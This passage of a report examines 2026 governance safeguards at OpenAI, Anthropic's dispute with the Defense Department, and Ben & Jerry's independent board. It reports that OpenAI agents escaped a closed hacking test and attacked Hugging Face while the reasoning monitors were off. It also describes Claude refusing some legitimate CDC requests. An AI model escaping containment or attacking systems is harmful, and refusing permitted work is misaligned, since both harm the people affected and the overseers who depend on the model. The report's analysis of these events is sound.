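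OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there.

Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two Foundation directors outside the company's board, including the committee's chair. California's wording is narrower, because the second person must be a "current" Foundation director. If that means someone who was a director in October 2025, OpenAI still had to take one of its existing directors off the company's board. OpenAI's description of its structure supports this reading, because in it OpenAI promised that a second director would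 "transition" to serving only the Foundation. If "current" means whoever is a director when the year ends, Christiano qualifies. He serves the purpose of the term either way, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

Christiano brings technical knowledge that the committee needs. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

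OpenAI's annual report on its mission would be one way for outsiders to verify some of this. The company had not published the first report by early September, but the deadline was still several weeks away.

### The committee and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped from a supposedly closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, were not running on these tests.

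These were decisions about safety and security during development, so the 2025 conditions applied to them. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or asked for its approval before resuming. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterward. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but this doesn't help him if the staff don't tell the directors. OpenAI's board had the same problem when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

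In August OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, because the model might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began releasing Astra the following week. In September it paused more work and then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported that month.

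OpenAI appears not to have said whether the committee ordered any of these steps, approved them or heard about them later. The committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (roughly, "OpenAI adds a well-known AI campaigner to its board"), so it presumably cleared Astra. By September 11 Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. If the executives paused on their own initiative, they may have acted responsibly, but the pauses would not be evidence that the committee can make them stop.

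OpenAI's written policies also lag behind the conditions. It last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the text doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level, but by early September it had put Astra at that level for cyber capabilities without updating it. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls this a weaker version, largely limited to models that OpenAI releases outside the company. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the second policy, but the stricter Preparedness Framework remains voluntary except where the committee insists on it.

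### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack when he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026. The subpoena concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over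 a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed or faced reports of models breaking into other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

The suit rests on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large, and on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could bring such claims against a company that had never been a charity, and neither news account mentions the 2025 memorandum or any involvement by Delaware, so the lawsuit is not clear evidence that the conditions work. He may also have found these claims easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only duty, for which he would need to know why the directors acted as they did. A nuisance claim can rest on what OpenAI's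 agents did to Hugging Face.

The suit also gives some legal weight to promises OpenAI made outside any contract. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If he wins on this point, a company that abandons a voluntary safety policy while still advertising it could be sued. A company could avoid this risk by promising less in public.

### Musk's private lawsuit

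Elon Musk sued as a private individual to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had helped found and fund the nonprofit, and he claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission by building a business for private gain. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations, so Musk would still have to prove that it had, even if he overturned the verdict on appeal.

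Time limits on lawsuits are a problem when a safety commitment weakens gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took investment from Microsoft the same year and widened Microsoft's rights later. A founder who waits to see whether each step does harm may miss the deadline to sue. The attorneys general are in a better position because OpenAI made specific promises to them in October 2025, so a breach in 2026 would be recent. They also don't compete with OpenAI, whereas Musk owns a rival AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

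The public has, however, learned more from Musk's lawsuit than from the attorneys general. Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the Foundation both came out at the trial. OpenAI's regular meetings with Bonta's office are confidential, and the public does not know what the two sides discuss or how often they meet.

### Weaker than the old structure or stronger?

OpenAI claims the new structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It made several changes because of the talks with the attorneys general and believes that it and the public are better off for them. It has a reasonable case. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board had broad authority on paper but could not keep Altman out after firing him in 2023. The committee now has defined powers and a chair who owes no duty to the company, and OpenAI has to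 notify a state official before making the most important changes.

Critics note that the nonprofit gave up full management control of the business. The mission used to come first in every decision, but the company's directors must now put it first only on safety and security. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. Investors now gain from every further increase in OpenAI's value and may press harder for growth. The activist Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed models is some evidence against this, though he gave it seven months later.

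The disagreement is partly about what to compare the outcome with. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission. Both judgments can be right, because the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's authority over a smaller range of decisions but made that authority easier to enforce. How much this protects the public depends on what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, and the contract that might define this is secret.

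### A stock-market listing

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself cancel any of the conditions. The duty to consider only the mission is in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the Foundation could keep its Class N shares while the public bought ordinary ones.

Investors might still ask for changes before buying, such as a vote on directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most kinds of shares that vote on directors, or to weaken the Class N shares. The Foundation's board would therefore have to decide whether to accept less control in return for a more successful sale. Nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company that would receive the money. California would get 21 days' notice of any material cut in the Class N rights.

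The committee's approval right is less secure, because the company and the Foundation can amend their contract as long as they send material amendments to Bonta. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a listing. But a listing could also make the conditions easier to check. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to explain who controls them and disclose important contracts, so OpenAI's prospectus might show outsiders for the first time what the committee can block.

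## Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense: a customer demands that limits be removed

In the autumn of 2025, while two state attorneys general were seeking safety terms from OpenAI, the US Department of Defense was asking Anthropic to remove two limits on the department's use of its Claude models. The limits barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused and lost its contracts with the department. In March 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The two sides were still fighting over the designation in court in late November.

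### Limits that the department first accepted

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

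Anthropic gave the department a looser usage policy than its ordinary customers had. The department could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting, and Lin found no sign that it saw a supply-chain risk before March 2, 2026.

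The limits were covenants, and Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the department kept them. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would not have known unless someone told it.

Anthropic did have some leverage, because it still owned Claude and could decline to supply the next version. An installed model stays as it is, so the department needed newly trained models from Anthropic to keep up with the technology. DeepMind's founders lacked this leverage because they had sold the company that made their technology.

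### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his policy.

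Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, the day Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Hegseth called Amodei's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

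Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Department of Defense would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

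Negotiations continued even then. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation the same day. Michael had written the memo justifying it two days earlier, calling Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memo. The department may have been using the designation to get better terms.

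### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses while the military depends on it, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do.

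Michael said in a court declaration, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles might not have time for that. Anthropic was apparently trying to make a rigid rule more flexible, but this gave the department its best evidence that a private company wanted a role in operations. Lin found nothing in the record showing that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond the usage policy itself.

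Amodei did not dispute that the department makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On this view, a seller may decide what it sells, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can use another supplier.

He had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A developer is well placed to make that judgment about its own product. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records about Americans, too many for any human staff to combine, and a model could turn them into detailed profiles of everyone. The government's objection is stronger here, because legislators normally decide how to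 fill a gap in surveillance law. But until they act, a supplier that sees the gap has to decide whether to sell its product for the uses the gap allows.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the limits would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about borderline cases and who would decide them.

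According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael later complained in a CNBC interview on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been exaggerating, or he may have feared that a ban on autonomous warfare would affect any software that helps select targets.

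### The agreement OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces OpenAI's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two sound almost identical to Anthropic's limits. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics wondered why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had just rejected from Anthropic.

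The contract language that OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons by itself where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract therefore forbids such use only where another rule already does, and the department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI's red line seems to forbid such use altogether.

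Suppose OpenAI's model helps direct a fleet of armed drones, and department policy requires an officer to approve every strike. The contract then forbids the model to order a strike alone. Two years later, the department changes its policy so that drones defending a ship may fire without approval. The contract now allows this too, although nobody has amended it or asked OpenAI. The same could happen without a policy change if the department's lawyers concluded that an officer who switches on the drones in the morning has exercised enough control over the strikes they make that afternoon.

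Under Anthropic's terms, the department would have needed Anthropic's consent in both cases. People could still disagree about what "lethal autonomous warfare" means, but the department could not have settled the disagreement by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI's clause is weak in a similar way to a contract that requires a supplier to follow its own safety policy, including any later amendments, except that OpenAI's clause lets the customer, rather than the supplier, loosen the limit.

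OpenAI could reply that the contract also cites a particular version of a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 25, 2023. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether such wording can fix the law as it stood at signing. The date helps OpenAI's case, but it appears in a sentence about testing AI systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, so a court could decide that the contract fixes the testing standard but not the rule on human control.

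Within days of the announcement, amid public criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording on domestic surveillance to the agreement. OpenAI evidently still had some bargaining power after the deal was public, perhaps because the department had just lost one leading supplier and did not want a dispute with another.

OpenAI has a better way than Anthropic had of checking how the department uses its models. It provides them only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own safety systems around them. These include classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, which OpenAI can update. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the department is respecting the red lines, and it criticizes other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism applied to Anthropic, which could not observe how the department used Claude. In a leaked memo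 to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the contract. OpenAI's larger difficulty is that detecting a use doesn't settle whether the contract forbids it. If the department, which helps write the law, says that a use is lawful, OpenAI has to argue the legal question with it.

### Two designations and two courts

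The department designated Anthropic under two laws in the US Code, known as section 3252 and section 4713. On March 9, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What Anthropic challenged | Ruling | What the ruling left open |
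|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Section 3252 designation and the wider bans | The judge blocked them while the case continued | Whether they were lawful |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 designation | The judges declined to suspend it but sped up the case | Whether it was lawful |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Section 3252 designation and the wider bans | The judge found them unlawful and blocked the designation permanently | The section 4713 designation |
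| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 designation | The judges upheld it by two votes to one | Whether the full court will rehear the case |

The lawsuits are about how far a government customer may punish a supplier for insisting on a safety condition. None of these rulings is about whether the department had to respect Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic did not ask for its contract back on its own terms.

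Anthropic won four of its five claims before Lin in August, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public statements protected by the First Amendment. She also held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and broke the laws governing federal agencies.

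Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The department first claimed that Anthropic might have a secret way into models it had already delivered. By August the department had largely abandoned this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's criticism made the company untrustworthy. Section 3252 also did not give Hegseth the power to order every defense contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

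Lin's reasoning on free speech protects a company that argues for its limits in public. A supplier that insisted on the same terms privately would find it harder to prove that the government was punishing it for its speech. It would have to rely more on the other grounds, and a month later the D.C. Circuit rejected similar arguments under the second law.

The D.C. Circuit had already been cautious in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are.

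In September those two judges formed the majority. Section 4713 of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, even without bad intentions. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but they thought the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). By Anthropic's own account, it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work it considered necessary and authorized.

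*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. In one such incident, which Lin had discussed, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Lin saw no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The D.C. Circuit did not need to find malice, so it could count the refusals as evidence that Anthropic's choices affect what Claude will do.

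Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under this law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her distinction between open restrictions and sabotage matters for ordinary purchasing. A saboteur hides what a product will do, while Anthropic told the department about its restrictions in advance and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

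If the majority's reading stands, a supplier that builds its limits into a model may be in more danger than one that only writes them into the contract, because trained refusals and automatic filters can stop a model from working during an operation and a contract clause cannot. OpenAI's safeguards rely on such filters. The department has no dispute with OpenAI at present, but the majority's reasoning could apply to the company if one arose.

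Together, the rulings leave narrower restrictions than Hegseth originally announced. The department may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.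 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

The two limits survived because Anthropic was willing to lose the contract. No court order required the department to accept them, and no outside body enforced them. In a statement after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said no amount of intimidation or punishment would change its position.

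Anthropic directly lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. By September 2026, the department was preparing to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The designation increased the loss because defense contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic estimates the total at billions of dollars in missed business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (roughly, "The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude") in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has confirmed this figure, and Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was trying to show judges that it was suffering serious harm. In March, Amodei assured customers that the designation did not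 affect the vast majority of them (2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

Refusing also brought Anthropic some business. According to Built In, people uninstalled ChatGPT at a much higher rate in the days after OpenAI announced its agreement, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. The dispute didn't keep investors away either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, about 400 times the maximum value of the defense contract.

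A smaller company would have found it much harder to do the same. Hegseth's deadline would have forced a start-up that earned most of its revenue from defense to choose between the limits and bankruptcy. Even a large supplier has to consider that the government can do more than take its business elsewhere. It threatened to compel Anthropic by law and told other companies not to deal with it. If the designation survives, other suppliers will have a strong reason not to ask for limits.

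The public gained less from Anthropic's refusal than the company's losses might suggest. Anthropic's limits apply only to Claude, and the department now has agreements with OpenAI, Google and others that allow lawful uses generally. An official who wanted to do something Anthropic prohibits could try a competitor's model. The department would have been in a weaker position if several leading laboratories had insisted on the same two limits, because Hegseth could not have pointed to other suppliers who had never raised them. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a brief they filed with the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but their employers had already signed or would soon sign their own agreements.

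The department still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said only that it was not using Claude for war, for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

Anthropic may also get another chance to negotiate. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and soon discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began using the model around the same time. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. It isn't publicly known whether the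 agency accepted the two limits to get the model.

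## Unilever and Ben & Jerry's: twenty-five years of an independent board inside a parent company

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker, in 2000, the two companies agreed to one of the most developed attempts to protect a company's mission by contract after an acquisition. The terms protect a social mission rather than safety, but they created the kind of independent board that DeepMind's founders wanted inside Google, and judges have since had to rule on what such a board can do.

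### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the brand to campaign on subjects such as military spending and LGBTQ+ rights. In April 2000, Unilever offered $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000). The founders said in a joint statement that they would have preferred to stay independent (Food Online, 2000). The independent directors later claimed in court that Unilever's lawyers had designed the protections for the company's social mission to make Unilever's bid stand out. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said that the board's permanence distinguished this sale from others involving socially responsible businesses: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

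The *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), a court filing, includes the full merger agreement, which Unilever signed through its American subsidiary, Conopco. The agreement gives Ben & Jerry's an eleven-member board: the chief executive, seven independent directors, two directors chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Unilever. The independent directors nominate their own successors every year, and Unilever must elect them. Unilever may remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors request it in writing.

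The board does not run the company, however. The agreement divides decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who has the last word | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | Unilever must not prevent Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations |
| New products, recipes, marketing and use of the trademark | The board can block the chief executive if a majority reasonably finds a step contrary to the brand's essential integrity | The chief executive proposes and carries out the work |
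| Annual business plan | Unilever | The board must have a chance to reach agreement first |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever | A committee of the board takes part in the discussions |
| Finance, operations and everything the agreement does not assign | Unilever | No stated power |

Suppose the chief executive wants to replace real vanilla with a cheaper flavoring. The board can stop this to protect the brand. But if Unilever adopts a business plan that leaves too little money for real vanilla, the board can only argue against the plan.

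Unilever cannot amend the agreement unless Ben & Jerry's consents through its own board. The parties also agreed in advance that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that a court could order specific performance. This should have spared them the usual argument over whether money would be an adequate remedy.

The terms on who may sue are much weaker. The agreement names two people, Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, who can enforce certain promises and have their legal fees paid. Those promises include staff benefits, a living wage, operations in Vermont and a $5 million fund for socially minded suppliers. They do not include the social mission, although Food Online reported in 2000 that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, to guarantee it. Individual directors can sue over appointments to the board and removals from it. Nobody outside the contract can enforce the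 clauses on the mission and the brand, so that right belongs to Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owns. The agreement does not specify who decides whether Ben & Jerry's will sue its owner.

### Sales in the occupied Palestinian territories

According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a critical study from Harvard, the directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. The directors credit the board with keeping a Vermont factory open and resisting cheaper ingredients during this time. If they are right, the board had influence beyond its formal powers, since closing a factory is an operational decision. Because the disputes were private, it is hard to tell how often the board lost.

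In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. Legal Newsline's *Parent company of Ben & Jerry's defeats class action over Israel boycott* reports that Unilever fought the resolution for a year, although the directors claim that it initially supported them. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and an activist investor intervened. Fried and Reiter add that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value, though the boycott may explain only part of that loss, since a company of Unilever's size can lose that much for many reasons.

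The Israeli licensee took legal action against Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold him the Israeli business, on terms that he would market the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Corporate Board Member's *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Fiasco* describes the sale as an attempt to defuse the tension. Ben & Jerry's independent board had not consented. It could veto the chief executive's licensing of the trademark, but Unilever made this deal itself.

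The independent directors sued in July 2022, on their own behalf and in the name of Ben & Jerry's. In August Judge Andrew Carter refused a preliminary injunction because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He refused it even though the parties had agreed in a clause that any breach would cause such harm.

The parties settled in December 2022, and the sale stood. Unilever promised, more clearly than before, to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and the brand, and to consult the board and get its approval before making decisions that affect either. It also agreed to give $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In an amendment, it promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

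In August 2023 another judge of the same federal court, Lorna Schofield, dismissed a Michigan pension fund's suit against Unilever for not telling investors about the 2020 resolution sooner. She reasoned that Unilever had no duty to disclose the resolution because it had ultimate control over whether to carry it out (The New Arab's *Unilever wins shareholder case over Ben & Jerry's Israel boycott*). The case was about disclosure and did not settle the board's rights under the merger agreement, but Unilever won on the basis that its subsidiary's independent board could not put the decision into effect on its own.

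### The suit of November 2024

The directors sued again on November 13, 2024, claiming that Unilever was silencing Ben & Jerry's. The most detailed account is the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the foundation, the company's charity, filed jointly with the directors. It gives one side's allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial.

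According to the brief, the board and the company's managers proposed a statement in December 2023 calling for a "permanent and immediate ceasefire" in Gaza. Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it, then blocked three more statements on Gaza over the next six months. In January 2025 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, blocked an Inauguration Day post about the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever also refused to let some of the settlement money go to groups Mittal had chosen, including Human Rights Watch.

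Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's, but it had a commercial reason for caution. Fortune (2024) reported that Unilever was losing sales in Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia because of anger over Western policy on Gaza. In February 2024 its chief executive, Hein Schumacher, said publicly that Unilever took no position on the war, but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views." If the directors' account is right, Unilever was already blocking those views by then.

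The directors allege that in February 2024 ter Kulve told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board," and threatened to fire him if its members did not change. Stever's performance review criticized him for repeatedly giving in to the board. On March 3, 2025, Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace Stever within days, before the board had appointed the committee that Unilever was supposed to consult. Unilever maintains that he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

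Even if the directors can prove all of this, the merger agreement gives them only a right to good-faith consultation about the chief executive. Unilever could have listened to the committee for a month and then dismissed him anyway. This gives a chief executive good reason to side with the parent company, even though he has to carry out the board's decisions on the mission.

The directors also claim that Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent position at a new, Unilever-funded nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped the lawsuit, and said Unilever would publicize allegations against her if she refused. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) lists some of these allegations, including that she created a "toxic" workplace and wasted resources by objecting to changes in ingredients. The foundation listed the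 allegations to rebut them, so it may not present Unilever's case well. But if Unilever counted objections to ingredient changes as misconduct, it was criticizing Mittal for work that the agreement assigns to the board.

Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter that Cohen posted for him, he wrote that the merger agreement had been meant to protect the company's independence in perpetuity and that this independence was gone (Fortune, 2025). His resignation attracted a lot of attention, but the parent company took further action three months later.

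### A new owner and new rules for directors

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice-cream division (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). The Magnum Ice Cream Company, led by ter Kulve, became independent on December 6, 2025, and Unilever kept a stake of just under 20 percent. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's special governance.

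Within ten days, Magnum introduced new eligibility rules for the board. Directors could serve at most nine years, including years already served, and had to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The term limit disqualified Mittal and two other directors. Three more refused to sign the code, which the directors say would have given Magnum control over their personal phones. By late January 2026, six of the board's eight members had gone, and the two who remained were linked to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). The directors had also nominated Chris Miller, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission. Ter Kulve first welcomed his appointment as "excellent news," but Magnum then refused to seat him.

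A Magnum spokesperson called it "nonsensical" to suggest that the company had dismantled the board, according to Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026). By the company's account, three directors made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign the code, and the nine-year limit applies across Magnum's business. In court, the defendants argued that they had lawfully amended the bylaws and that the directors had given up the right to object.

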